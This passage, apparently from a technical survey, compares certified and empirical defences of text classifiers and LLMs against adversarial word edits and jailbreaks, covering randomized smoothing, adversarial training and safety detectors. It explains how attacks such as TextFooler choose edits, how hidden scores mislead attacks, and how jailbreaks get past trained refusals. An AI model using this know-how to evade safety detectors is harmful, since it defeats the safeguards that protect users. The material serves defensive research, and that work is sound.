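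Reducing the risk of a false certificate shrinks the certified radius only slightly. To keep the chance of any false certificate among a million texts below 5%, the defender can set the risk per text to one in 20 million. With Gaussian noise and 100,000 copies, this lowers the largest possible radius from about 3.8σ to 3.6σ. If 95% of the copies get answer A, the radius falls only from 1.62σ to 1.61σ.

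Drawing fewer copies doesn't make a certificate less reliable, because the procedure allows for the extra uncertainty by certifying a smaller radius. If 95 out of 100 copies get answer A, the radius is 1.01σ, compared with 1.62σ for the same share of 100,000 copies. The risk of a false certificate is at most 0.1% in both cases.

This reasoning requires fresh, unpredictable noise for every text. If the software reuses the same random numbers, an attacker who knows them can try altered texts until the noisy copies give a misleading vote.

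Certificates for the smoothed classifier also don't cover the base classifier. If a company uses the base classifier for its traffic to save money, a single synonym could still change the answer.

### The text received may not be the original

A deployed classifier certifies the text it receives, which somebody may already have altered.

Suppose an email filter labels an email "harmless" and certifies this answer against any six word edits. Several things could have happened before the email arrived:

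| What happened | Is the certificate valid? | Is "harmless" correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague wrote an ordinary email | yes | yes |
| A spammer changed four words, but the filter would have missed the original too | yes | no |
| A spammer changed ten words in an email that the filter would have caught | yes | no |
| A spammer wrote a new email that looks harmless | yes | no |

The filter's output is the same in all four cases. Cullen and colleagues make the general point that a certificate gives a distance within which the answer can't change, but doesn't show whether the answer is correct or whether somebody has attacked the text. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) likewise warns that robustness and accuracy are "two disjoint concepts" and that guarantees can create a false sense of security.

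When an email has a radius of six edits, the defender learns that if it was altered from an original, either the filter would have given the original the same answer or the attacker made at least seven edits. If the original had a radius too, changing the answer took even more edits. With a radius of three around the original, it took at least ten, because otherwise some text would lie within both radii and need two different labels. But the defender can't calculate the original's radius without the original.

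Cullen and colleagues conclude that the absence of a certificate is the only information a defender can rely on. This seems slightly too strong. As they acknowledge, if the defender knows that the attacker can't have made more than six edits, the certificate does prove that the attack didn't change the answer. But defenders seldom have reason to assume such a limit, since a spammer can rewrite the whole email.

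They also warn that publishing the radius can help attackers. An attacker who knows that no edit of up to six words will work can skip those and try only larger ones. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

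## How do smoothing certificates compare with adversarial training?

Adversarial training gives no proof of robustness, but the trained model needs only one run to classify a text. Like smoothing, adversarial training uses altered texts, but it searches for alterations that make the model fail instead of drawing them at random.

### Training on the worst edit found

Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, describe the standard form as a minimum over a maximum. Training chooses the model's parameters θ to minimise the average, over all training texts x with labels y, of

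max loss(θ, x′, y) over all x′ in S(x)

As before, S(x) is the set of permitted alterations. The loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. Each training step searches for the altered text with the highest loss (the inner maximum) and then adjusts θ to lower that loss.

With images, the search can follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel affects the loss. Words can't change by small amounts, so a direct search would mean running an attack on every training text, again and again. FreeLB, a widely used method from 2020, avoids this by searching among embeddings:

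1. Add a small vector δ to the text's word vectors and compute the loss.
2. Calculate how the loss depends on δ and on θ, and store the second result.
3. Move δ a short step in the direction that raises the loss. If δ is now longer than a limit ε, shrink it to length ε.
4. Repeat this K times, then update θ once with the stored results from all K steps.

PGD, an older method from computer vision, makes the same kind of search but trains only on the final δ.

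In *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026), FreeLB takes three steps of length 0.025 to 0.15, with ε between 0.15 and 0.6. In BERT, even the most common words are on average 0.83 away from their five closest neighbours, so on that scale the search would rarely reach another word's vector. Similarly, Wang and Lin say these methods have had limited success because changes to embeddings may not represent real adversarial texts well.

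ASCC and DNE, both from 2021, keep the search closer to real words by allowing only weighted averages of the vectors for a word and its listed synonyms. In the earlier example with "good" at (1.0, 0.2), "fine" at (0.8, 0.5) and "nice" at (0.9, 0.1), these averages fill the triangle between the three points, which is called the convex hull. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give the point (0.92, 0.27). The triangle is smaller than the box that interval bound propagation uses, but most of its points still aren't words. Zeng and colleagues explain that these methods sample points in the hull and use gradients to find more damaging ones.

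The simplest form of adversarial training is to run an attack on some of the training texts and add the successful alterations to the training data. These alterations are real texts, but they exploit the weaknesses of the attacked model, and the newly trained model may have others.

None of these searches is exhaustive, so low loss on the edits they find doesn't prove that the model is safe from all the others.

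### Two kinds of figure

Smoothing methods minimise the average loss over random noise, rather than the highest loss as adversarial training does. Their certificates hold however the defender trained the base classifier, so the defender can also train it adversarially. Salman and colleagues did this for images in 2019.

True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, as in this invented example for one fixed set of edits:

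| Model | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed | 60% | 70% | between 60% and 70% |
| Adversarially trained | no proof | 80% | between 0% and 80% |

An adversarially trained model could be more robust than a smoothed one, because the lack of a proof doesn't mean that harmful edits exist. For the same reason, a smoothed model with a certified accuracy of 60% isn't necessarily less robust than an adversarially trained model that keeps 80% of its answers under attack.

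The two figures usually cover different edits too. A RanMASK certificate for four words covers every replacement of those words, including nonsense. TextFooler substitutes only similar words, but it may replace more than four words.

### RanMASK under attack

Zeng and colleagues ran three attacks on RanMASK and on four adversarially trained models, all based on RoBERTa. BERT-Attack uses a language model to suggest new words, and DeepWordBug changes characters. These are the results for AG News, where RanMASK hid 90% of the words:

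| Method | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | Certified words (median) | Model runs per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.9% | 15.8% | 26.7% | 33.0% | no proof | 1 |
| PGD | 95.0% | 22.3% | 30.0% | 38.8% | no proof | 1 |
| FreeLB | 93.9% | 24.6% | 28.3% | 44.0% | no proof | 1 |
| Training on HotFlip's output | 93.4% | 21.3% | 26.8% | 37.6% | no proof | 1 |
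| Training on harmful synonyms | 93.3% | 23.7% | 39.1% | 49.7% | no proof | 1 |
| RanMASK, averaging | 89.1% | 42.7% | 30.0% | 45.4% | no proof | 100 |
| RanMASK, voting | 91.2% | 55.1% | 41.1% | 57.5% | at most 4 | 100 |

(Clean accuracy comes from the TextFooler test and differs slightly in the other two. The certified figure is the published one with the correction for the error in the certification routine.)

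"Voting" is the usual smoothed classifier. "Averaging" adds up the base classifier's raw scores for each label over all noisy copies and picks the label with the highest total. Averaging can pick a different label from voting, so the certificate doesn't cover it.

Zeng and colleagues also tested on film reviews (SST2 and IMDB) and on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for the inference task. With voting, RanMASK beats the best adversarially trained model in ten of the twelve combinations of dataset and attack. With averaging, it does so in only four: all three attacks on IMDB, and TextFooler on AG News.

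Both losses with voting are on SST2. A refinement turns them into wins by using a language model to hide unlikely words more often. However, the certificate assumes that every set of words is equally likely to be hidden, so it doesn't apply to this version.

Only the AG News model has any certificate. For the other datasets, Zeng and colleagues hid 30% or 15% of the words, which is too few to certify robustness to even one changed word. Three quarters of the comparison therefore tests a voting defence with no proof of robustness.

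### RSMI: noise and masking guided by gradients

*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (Moon, Joty and colleagues, 2023) combines smoothing with adversarial training. Its method, RSMI, calculates how strongly the loss depends on each word and masks two to four of the words that matter most, assuming that an attacker has probably changed some of them. It then runs the model with Gaussian noise in three or four of its layers. RSMI takes a vote over five runs, and if the result isn't clear enough, it takes another 50 votes with different masks. During training, it also adds the gradients to the word vectors, which is a one-step version of the search in FreeLB.

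The table shows accuracy with RoBERTa under three substitution attacks.

| Method | IMDB: clean | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | AG News: clean | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.1% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 22.6% | 93.9% | 23.9% | 49.3% | 80.0% |
| FreeLB | 93.2% | 17.3% | 21.2% | 49.5% | 95.1% | 23.9% | 48.2% | 83.0% |
| Training on attack outputs | 94.4% | 28.9% | 31.6% | 51.4% | 94.0% | 61.0% | 70.9% | 81.3% |
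| SAFER | 93.2% | 31.8% | 39.2% | 45.4% | 93.6% | 49.3% | 68.9% | 81.6% |
| RSMI without masking at test time | 93.3% | 47.0% | 54.0% | 52.1% | 94.1% | 66.4% | 79.0% | 82.8% |
| RSMI | 93.0% | 73.4% | 76.2% | 83.0% | 94.3% | 74.1% | 81.9% | 88.6% |

Training on attack outputs did well for such a simple method. On AG News, adding 7,532 altered texts to a training set of 108,000 raised accuracy under TextFooler from 23.9% to 61.0%. FreeLB did worse, and its results depended heavily on the random starting point of training. In three training runs on IMDB, its accuracy under TextFooler ranged from 0.2% to 17.3%, while RSMI's stayed between 69.5% and 73.4%. The table shows the best run for each.

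RSMI comes with a theorem, but its radius is too large. For noise with standard deviation σ₁ in the first noisy layer and σ₂, σ₃ and so on in the later ones, it gives

(1/(2σ₁)) × (1 + σ₂²) × (1 + σ₃²) × … × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

With a single noisy layer, this formula has 1/(2σ₁) where Cohen's has σ₁/2, so the radius would grow without limit as the noise disappears. The mistake comes from a rescaling step in the proof that turns 1/σ into σ. The factors for the later layers are also unjustified, because the proof assumes that each layer's output is normally distributed. If a layer doubles its input, averaging over noise doesn't make the layer any smoother.

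Cohen's formula gives a valid radius if we count everything after the first noise as part of the base classifier. With three noisy layers at σ = 0.4 and pA = 0.99, this radius is 0.93, compared with 7.8 from the theorem. This correction is our own and is unpublished. The corrected radius still doesn't convert into a number of changed words, because the noise enters after the first transformer layer, where one changed word can already have moved every vector. A changed word can also change which words RSMI masks.

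Moon and colleagues acknowledge that an altered text may fall outside the radius, and describe their evidence for RSMI as empirical.

### Text-RS: a different amount of noise for each word

Text-RS, the method in *Random Smooth-based Certified Defense against Text Adversarial Attack*, adds Gaussian noise to the word vectors, with a different standard deviation σᵢ for each word. Words whose synonyms are farther away start with more noise, which training can reduce. The training objective also rewards the model for giving the same output with and without noise, and moves synonyms' vectors closer together.

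The theorem for Text-RS says that an attacker can't change the answer by replacing R words if, for each of them,

σᵢ ≥ 2√R × dᵢ / (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where dᵢ is the distance to the farthest listed synonym. (The published statement puts the share of words replaced in place of R, but the proof needs the number.) If σᵢ equals dᵢ and there are two labels, one replacement requires a pA of at least 0.84, and four require 0.977.

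The proof assumes that the noise keeps the same spread after the attack. But Text-RS sets the noise by the word, so replacing a word also changes the spread. In 300 dimensions, this is easy to detect. Suppose the new word gets 20% more noise. A base classifier can then answer A whenever the noisy vector is within a certain distance of the original word's vector. With a suitable distance, A gets about 98.7% of the vote before the swap and 1.3% after it, even if the two words are very close. The certificate for this text would be false. Using the same σ for all words would avoid the problem. (The counterexample is unpublished, and a trained network is unlikely to behave this way.)

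The results reported for Text-RS are accuracies under attack, not certified accuracies. This table shows them for a convolutional network on IMDB. ATFL trains on texts generated by FGPM, a gradient-based attack. GA and PSO search using populations of candidate texts, and HLA uses only the model's final label.

| Method | Clean | GA | PWWS | PSO | HLA | FGPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.8% | 7.3% | 5.3% | 6.8% | 14.5% | 4.4% |
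| ATFL | 86.5% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 72.5% | 74.0% | 79.0% |
| ASCC | 84.7% | 79.0% | 77.2% | 77.9% | 78.3% | 80.9% |
| Interval bound propagation | 83.2% | 77.5% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| RanMASK | 85.6% | 75.0% | 75.4% | 70.6% | 75.1% | 77.6% |
| Text-RS | 86.7% | 82.3% | 81.8% | 80.6% | 80.8% | 85.1% |

Text-RS does best under every attack here, but not on AG News with the same kind of network. There, its average accuracy over the five attacks is 88.7%, against 88.5% for ATFL, a difference too small to be meaningful with 500 test texts. ATFL has the higher clean accuracy (92.7% against 90.4%).

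### Does voting only confuse the attacks?

TextFooler uses changes in the model's confidence to choose which words to replace. If all 100 noisy copies of a text get the same label, removing a word often leaves the vote at 100, so the vote count gives the attack no information about that word. The averaged scores still change slightly, and the attack can use those changes to choose words.

Zeng and colleagues measured the effect with BERT on AG News, where an ordinary model kept 5.6% accuracy under TextFooler:

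| Method | TextFooler, averaging | TextFooler, voting |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 26.1% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 13.2% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 47.3% | 51.9% |

With voting, masking 5% of the words makes the model look more robust than masking 90%, although only the heavier masking gives a certificate. Most of the apparent robustness of SAFER and the lightly masked model comes from hiding the scores from the attacker. Zeng and colleagues warn about this and recommend averaging the scores for research comparisons.

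Moon and colleagues found a related effect when they masked one to five words. With one word masked at random, the attack succeeded on 86.7% of texts when the model used a single noisy copy, and on 100% when it averaged 50 copies. A single copy gives a different score each time, which misleads the attack, and averaging removes this protection. But masking so few words couldn't certify anything, so the result is weak evidence about heavy noise.

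Some of the benefit remains. With 90% masking and averaged scores, RanMASK is still far more robust to TextFooler than the ordinary model. In the Text-RS experiments, adding noise at test time to an ordinarily trained network raised its accuracy under HLA from 14.5% to 75.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.8% to 78.4%. Hidden scores can't explain this gain because HLA doesn't use scores, but labels that change from one query to the next may still disrupt the attack.

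RSMI is harder to judge. For the main comparison, Moon and colleagues replaced the second vote with averaging to avoid misleading the attacks. But they also say the random two-stage procedure makes it harder for an attack to find the right direction, and an attacker could overcome that by repeating queries. Removing a word can also change which other words RSMI masks, so TextFooler's estimates of how much each word matters may be wrong.

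A better test would use an attack designed for a smoothed classifier. The attacker could run a copy of the base classifier on many noisy texts, use the averaged scores to choose edits, and check whether the vote has changed. No such attack on smoothed text models seems to have been published. For images, *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) found that settings that gave high certified robustness were very different from those that defeated attacks while preserving accuracy. The two masking rates in RanMASK show a similar mismatch.

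A single model can also look robust because its scores give an attacker little guidance. Wang and Lin describe this "illusion of robustness" in overconfident models, whose probabilities hardly change in response to small edits.

None of this weakens a correct certificate, but voting alone doesn't provide one. *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest* (2022) describes a defence that votes over random samples of a text's words or sentences but has no certificate. The RanMASK formula with β set to 1 could supply one if the defence samples a fixed number of words and the samples are small enough.

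### Does adversarial training fail on new attacks?

Zeng and colleagues say that adversarially trained models often fail against attacks stronger than those used in training. *RobustMask* (2025), a paper about protecting search rankings, claims that defences against character changes are typically ineffective against word substitutions, and vice versa.

The results for FreeLB and PGD partly support this. Neither method trains on text attacks, so every attack is unseen in training, and the gains are small. In Wang and Lin's tests on SST2, PGD raised BERT's accuracy from 6.6% to 8.7% under TextFooler and from 28.1% to 34.3% under TextBugger, which changes both characters and words. With DeBERTa, a later BERT variant, accuracy hardly changed under TextFooler and fell slightly under TextBugger. Wang and Lin used five search steps of 0.03. If that is the length of each step, the search covered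 only about 0.15 in total, which may be too short to resemble a word swap.

Training on real words carries over better. The model that Zeng and colleagues trained on harmful synonyms had never seen a deliberate misspelling, yet its largest gain on AG News was against DeepWordBug:

| Dataset | Gain under TextFooler | Gain under DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 7.9 points | 16.7 points |
| SST2 | 4.2 points | 6.5 points |
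| IMDB | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| SNLI | 10.3 points | 16.1 points |

This contradicts *RobustMask*'s claim, at least in one direction. Other methods did worse on IMDB, where training on adversarial examples from HotFlip lowered accuracy under DeepWordBug attacks from 48.5% to 42.5%.

ATFL trains on one attack, so its results also help test whether adversarial training protects against unfamiliar ones. On IMDB, it kept 79.0% accuracy under the attack it trained on and between 69.7% and 74.0% under the four others. This drop is small compared with the gain over an ordinary model, which kept at most 14.5%.

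All five of those attacks substitute synonyms. The results differ for BERT under attacks that use a language model to suggest replacements. Accuracy on IMDB is 29% to 33% for ATFL, and only 33% to 37% for RanMASK and 38% to 41% for Text-RS. These attacks work well against all the defences, including the smoothing ones.

Moon and colleagues report that the benchmark *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) found methods that depend on synonym lists much less effective when the defender didn't know the attacker's list. This weakness applies to ASCC and DNE, and also to SAFER, whose certificate covers only swaps from its own list.

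A more thorough search for attacks can lower a model's accuracy more than a new kind of edit can. In the 2019 typo experiment, trying every permitted typo cut an adversarially trained model's accuracy to about a third of what it was under HotFlip, which used the same kind of edit.

### What an answer costs

Adversarial training adds computation mainly during training. In Moon and colleagues' measurements, FreeLB took 2.8 times as long to train as an ordinary model but was just as fast at test time. RSMI took 1.9 times as long to train and 3.5 times as long to answer. In the same measurements, SAFER answered as fast as an ordinary model, which is possible only if it used a single noisy copy of the text for each answer.

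These are the numbers of model runs in the experiments:

| Method | Runs per answer | Runs per certificate |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, FreeLB, ASCC | 1 | no certificate |
| RanMASK under attack | 100 | none computed |
| RanMASK when certifying | 1,000 | 5,000 more |
| *CERT-ED* and AdaptDel | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| RSMI | 5 or 55, plus a gradient calculation | none computed |
| Text-RS | apparently 20 | none reported |

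Twenty copies are very few for a certificate. Even if all of them get the same label, the lower bound on pA is only 0.86 at a 5% risk of error. In the example for Text-RS with σᵢ equal to dᵢ, this bound covers one replaced word but not two.

Smoothing can also reduce clean accuracy more than adversarial training does. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, the adversarially trained models mostly stayed within about three points of the ordinary model's clean accuracy, and some exceeded it. RanMASK also stayed close with light masking, but certificates need heavy noise. On Yelp reviews with five possible ratings, Huang and colleagues report 69.3% clean accuracy for an ordinary RoBERTa and between 56% and 59% for RanMASK, *CERT-ED* and their own AdaptDel. The average certified radius for these three smoothed models was at most one word.

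A service that classifies a million texts a day would need a million model runs daily with FreeLB and a billion with smoothing at 1,000 copies per answer, not counting any computation for certificates.

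## Do the methods carry over to large language models?

A large language model (LLM) is a transformer with billions of parameters that writes text in response to a prompt. It works as a text classifier if the prompt asks for a label. The smoothing proofs treat the base classifier as a black box, so they also apply to an LLM, but they are harder to use.

Many LLMs are available only as a service that takes text and returns text. The defender can hide, replace, delete or shuffle words, but can't add Gaussian noise to the embeddings. Usually the defender can't train the model on noisy texts either, so the model makes more mistakes on them. The output may also be free text, which has no obvious way to count votes.

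Each vote also requires a full call to the model. For a 200-token prompt and a one-word answer, at an invented price of $1 per million tokens and one second per call, a single certificate costs:

| Noisy copies | Tokens read | Price | Time, one call after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 800,000 | $0.80 | 67 minutes |
| 100,000 | 20 million | $20 | 28 hours |

Running calls in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't lower the price. At a million prompts a day, even the smaller number of copies would cost $800,000 daily.

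### Letting the model repair the text

The SelfDenoise method of Ji, Hou and colleagues addresses the problem of noisy inputs without any training. It hides random words, as RanMASK does, then uses the same LLM to fill in the blanks and classify the completed text. They first presented it in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023), and then in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024).

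RanMASK's proof still applies, because the repair step receives only the masked text and so counts as part of the base classifier.

With Alpaca as the LLM, SelfDenoise kept 70.0% accuracy on AG News under DeepWordBug, compared with 58.0% for RanMASK and 58.5% for Alpaca alone. This test hid only 5% of the words, which is far too few for a certificate. Ji and colleagues also report higher certified accuracy than RanMASK, using 500 copies for each of 100 test texts. For that comparison they chose the best masking rate separately for each radius, which they express as a share of the words:

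| Radius | SST-2, words hidden | AG News, words hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2% | 20% | 50% |
| 3% | 30% | 70% |
| 4% | 30% | 80% |
| 5% | 70% | 80% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% |

The jumps occur roughly where the radius first includes a whole word. In a 20-word sentence, 4% is less than one word and 5% is exactly one. In a 43-word news item, the radius first reaches a whole word at 3%. As with RanMASK, the noise must hide more than half the words to cover one change, so the lower rates certify no edits.

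At rates of 70% and above, however, Ji and colleagues delete the blanks and classify the remaining words, because having the LLM fill in so many blanks can change the meaning. Every SelfDenoise certificate that covers a changed word therefore comes from a version in which the LLM doesn't fill in the blanks. Filling them in helped against attacks and deleting them helped with certificates, but no single version of the method did both.

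### Can the defender discard noisy copies that change the meaning?

CluCERT, by Wang and colleagues, tries to improve the vote by removing bad copies from it. It has five steps:

1. An LLM ranks the words of the text by importance, and the method keeps only the top ones.
2. The noise picks some of these words at random and replaces them with synonyms from WordNet and similar sources.
3. A filter groups the noisy copies by meaning and keeps only the largest group.
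4. The LLM labels the copies in that group.
5. The shares of the vote within the group go into a RanMASK-style formula for the radius.

Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT-3.5 with 1,000 copies per text and a 5% risk of error. They report these average certified radii, in words:

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
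| CluCERT without the filter | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

The proof doesn't support these radii. The objections here come from comparing the proof with the procedure and are unpublished. The first problem is that the proof assumes that if the noise replaces every word the attacker changed, the result is the same as without the attack. That is true when the noise replaces words with blanks, but a synonym depends on the word it replaces. Suppose a ten-word review contains "dull", the noise replaces eight of the ten words with synonyms, and the base classifier answers "negative" if it finds "dull" or one of its synonyms. Every noisy copy contains one of these words, so the vote is unanimous and the formula gives a radius of two words. If the attacker changes "dull" to "brilliant", every copy contains "brilliant" or one of its synonyms instead, and the whole vote changes.

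The filter can also make a nearly even vote look unanimous, and so as safe as a vote can be. Suppose that 510 of 1,000 copies form one group, all labelled negative, and the other 490 form a second group, all labelled positive. The filter keeps only the first group, so the vote is unanimously negative. If an edit moves just 20 copies from the first group to the second, the second group becomes the largest and the vote becomes unanimously positive.

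In their description of the experiments, Wang and colleagues instead keep the copies whose meaning is close enough to the input's. This doesn't help, because the input may be the attacked text. The same noisy copy could then be kept before the attack but not after it.

A filter can be valid if it judges each copy by fixed rules, without looking at the input or the other copies, but the discarded copies must still count in the total. Suppose the filter keeps 400 of 1,000 copies, 380 labelled A and 20 labelled B, and the 600 it discards are split evenly between A and B. The gap between A and B is 0.90 as a share of the kept copies, but 0.36 as a share of all copies, the same as before filtering. Only the 0.36 can be used in the total variation rule. A valid filter therefore helps only if it discards more votes for B than for A.

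CluCERT's first step weakens the guarantee further. Changing one word in the full text can change the LLM's ranking, so the shortened text may differ in several words.

Even a valid radius of one word would be undesirable on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The formula covers any replacement, including "five" for "three", which can change the correct answer.

The measured attack results don't depend on the proof. The TextBugger attack succeeded on 29.8% of AG News texts against CluCERT and 34.4% against SelfDenoise. CluCERT was also about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise, mainly because it looks up synonyms, which doesn't require an LLM.

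### What can a certificate say about generated text?

LLM developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that somebody has altered to get around this training. To certify a defence against jailbreaks, we need to reduce the model's behaviour to a yes-or-no question. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, describe three ways to do this:

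| What gets a yes or no | What the certificate guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A detector that reads the prompt | A harmful prompt stays flagged after small edits | What the LLM writes if the detector misses a prompt |
| The first word of the response | The response doesn't begin with "sure" | Harmful responses that begin differently |
| A judge that reads the response | The response is safe with at least a stated probability | Whether the response is true or useful |

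The third is the most general, since the judge could in principle also check code or mathematics. But Chen and colleagues consider it difficult in practice, and even a valid certificate may give only a weak guarantee. Suppose 99% of the responses to noisy copies are safe, the noise hides each token with probability 0.9, and the attacker changes two tokens. At least one of them is visible in 19% of the copies, so the guaranteed share of safe responses falls to 80%. If the system returns the response to one random copy, an attacker who tries five times has up to a 67% chance of getting a harmful response.

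Ji and colleagues avoid this by voting on the judgements first and then returning a response that received the majority judgement. But they use only ten copies, so even if all ten get the same judgement, the lower bound on its probability is 0.501 at a 0.1% risk of error. Their jailbreak results are therefore measurements rather than certificates. Against an attack that could query the defended model 20 times, SelfDenoise with 30% of the words hidden resisted 68% of 50 harmful requests. RanMASK resisted 66%, one request fewer, and the undefended model resisted 28%.

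A safety judgement also doesn't measure whether the model understood the prompt. Ji and colleagues checked this for SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters characters. With 30% noise, the model answered 76% of one attack's prompts by saying it didn't understand. They counted these answers as failures, but a certificate based only on safety would count them as successes.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) aims for a guarantee on the probability that the defence succeeds, which is different from a certified radius.

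### A detector with a very low threshold

Certifying a detector is the most practical of the three, because the LLM can still answer the original prompt if the detector doesn't flag it. Chen and colleagues find the worst case with the Neyman–Pearson construction, where pA is now the share of noisy copies that the detector flags. For texts, finding the worst case is a knapsack problem. Each noisy copy is an item whose weight is its probability before the attack and whose value is its probability afterwards. The worst detector flags copies with a total weight of pA and the smallest possible total value.

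A detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 changed tokens on a set of harmful requests. A detector based on Llama-3-8B averaged 6.41 when the attacker could only fill a reserved space at the end of the prompt. Both used noise that replaces tokens with random ones. Chen and colleagues prove that, for the same pA, this noise certifies a radius at least as large as hiding tokens does.

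The threshold for flagging a prompt has a large effect on such radii. Suppose the noise hides each token with probability 0.25, and the detector flags 99% of the noisy copies of a harmful prompt. The share it must still flag after an attack is:

| Tokens changed | Guaranteed share of copies flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24% |
| 2 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.6% |
| 4 | no guarantee |

A majority vote does not certify this prompt against even one changed token, but a threshold of 0.0046% certifies it against three. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this threshold, which it takes from Chen and colleagues.

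The system must also block every harmless prompt for which the detector flags more than about one in 22,000 noisy copies. The certificate doesn't measure these false alarms, so certified radii for detectors mean little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

### Smoothing text and images together

Delattre and colleagues study prompts that combine text with an image. The two may be harmful only in combination, so the detector has to judge them together. Their certificate guarantees that a prompt the detector labels "unsafe" will keep that label even if an attacker changes or adds up to d tokens and also changes the image by up to r in L2 norm.

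The noise replaces tokens at random and adds Gaussian noise to the image. For each noisy pair, the attack changes the probability of the text by a factor γ and that of the image by another factor. The two noises are independent, so the factors multiply. The worst-case detector flags the pairs with the smallest product, up to a cut-off c that makes their total probability before the attack equal to pA:

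Σ P(z) Φ(r/(2σ) + (σ/r) log(c/γ(z))) = pA

The sum runs over all noisy texts z, and P(z) is the probability of z before the attack. With text alone, the total probability changes in jumps as the cut-off moves, so there may be no cut-off that gives exactly pA. Because the image noise is continuous, including it ensures that such a cut-off exists. To get the guaranteed share after the attack, we replace P(z) with the new probability of z and subtract r/σ inside Φ.

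Hiding tokens instead of replacing them makes an example simpler. Take pA = 0.99, σ = 1, one changed token, and a 0.9 chance of hiding each token. For an image change of size 1, the detector must still flag at least 81.1% of the copies. We could also apply the Gaussian bound first, which leaves 90.8%, and then subtract 10 points for the text. That gives 80.8%, so the exact formula gains very little here. It matters more for large changes and low thresholds. For an image change of size 4, it guarantees 3.9%, while the two-step calculation guarantees nothing in that order and 0.3% in the reverse order. (The two-step comparison is ours.)

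On pairs made from a collection of hateful memes, the average certified image radius was 3.76 with one added token and 3.99 when only the image was smoothed. These averages cover only the 100 of 400 pairs where at least one method gave a useful certificate. Much of the radius comes from the low threshold, which adds 3.91σ to what a majority vote would certify. If σ was 1, as a related table suggests, that addition accounts for nearly all of the image-only radius.

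The text part is weaker when the attacker can change any token, not just add tokens at the end. It then averages 0.33 tokens, compared with 1.02 when only the text is smoothed. Each full certificate used 10,000 copies and took about 500 seconds on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor.

The theorem could also combine random word replacement with Gaussian noise on word vectors, but Delattre and colleagues don't test this combination, which would require access to the embeddings.

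### A theorem that doesn't match its proof

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, report much larger radii. They fine-tune Llama-3-8B on prompts with random tokens hidden, then take a vote over 100,000 copies. They report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens when 70% of the tokens stay visible.

Let ρ be the probability that the noise hides all the changed tokens. The theorem and the algorithm require pA − pB > 1 − 2ρ, but the proof gives the correct condition, pA − pB > 2 − 2ρ. With 70% of the tokens visible, ρ is 0.3 for a single changed token, so the gap would have to exceed 1.4, which is impossible. The valid radius at this setting is therefore zero for every prompt.

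The reported radii are too large even for the faulty condition. With 100,000 identical answers and a 0.1% risk of error, it allows at most seven tokens. (This check is also unpublished.)

Cheng and colleagues report that their defence cut the measured success rate of one automatic attack from 84.2% to 1.2%. Its effect on the model's usefulness is unclear, because the figure is 94.1% in one table and 67.9% in another for what is described as the same benchmark at the same setting. The full set of certificates took about 450 hours of computing on H100 processors.

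### Noise on the embeddings of an LLM

A defender who runs the model can still add noise to its word vectors. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called RESTA, which makes ten noisy copies of the user's part of the prompt. RESTA chooses each of the first 20 output tokens by a vote among the model's predictions for these copies. The model then continues from the prompt without noise, on the assumption that a response that starts as a refusal will usually remain one.

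The table shows results for Vicuna-13B against 100 existing jailbreak prompts. AlpacaEval and IFEval measure how well the model handles ordinary instructions:

| Defence | Attack success | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 61.5% | 47.0% |
| SmoothLLM | 7% | 27.8% | 24.0% |
| RESTA, σ = 0.8 | 9% | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 2% | 50.3% | 27.5% |

RESTA with σ = 1.0 lowered the success rate of a second attack, which rewrites requests in fluent language, only from 84.1% to 30.4%. The attackers prepared all these prompts without RESTA in mind, so an attack aimed at the defence might succeed more often.

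Hase and colleagues don't claim a certificate, and the noise used for these results couldn't give one, because it only stretches or shrinks each word vector along its own direction. If two words have vectors in different directions, their noisy versions practically never coincide, so the total variation distance between their distributions is 1 for any σ.

Ordinary Gaussian noise, which was also tested, could certify the vote on each of the first 20 tokens, given many more noisy copies of the prompt. The guarantee for all 20 tokens together would hold only within the smallest of their 20 radii, and the risk of error would add up over the 20 votes. The rest of the response would have no guarantee, because the model writes it from the attacker's prompt without noise.
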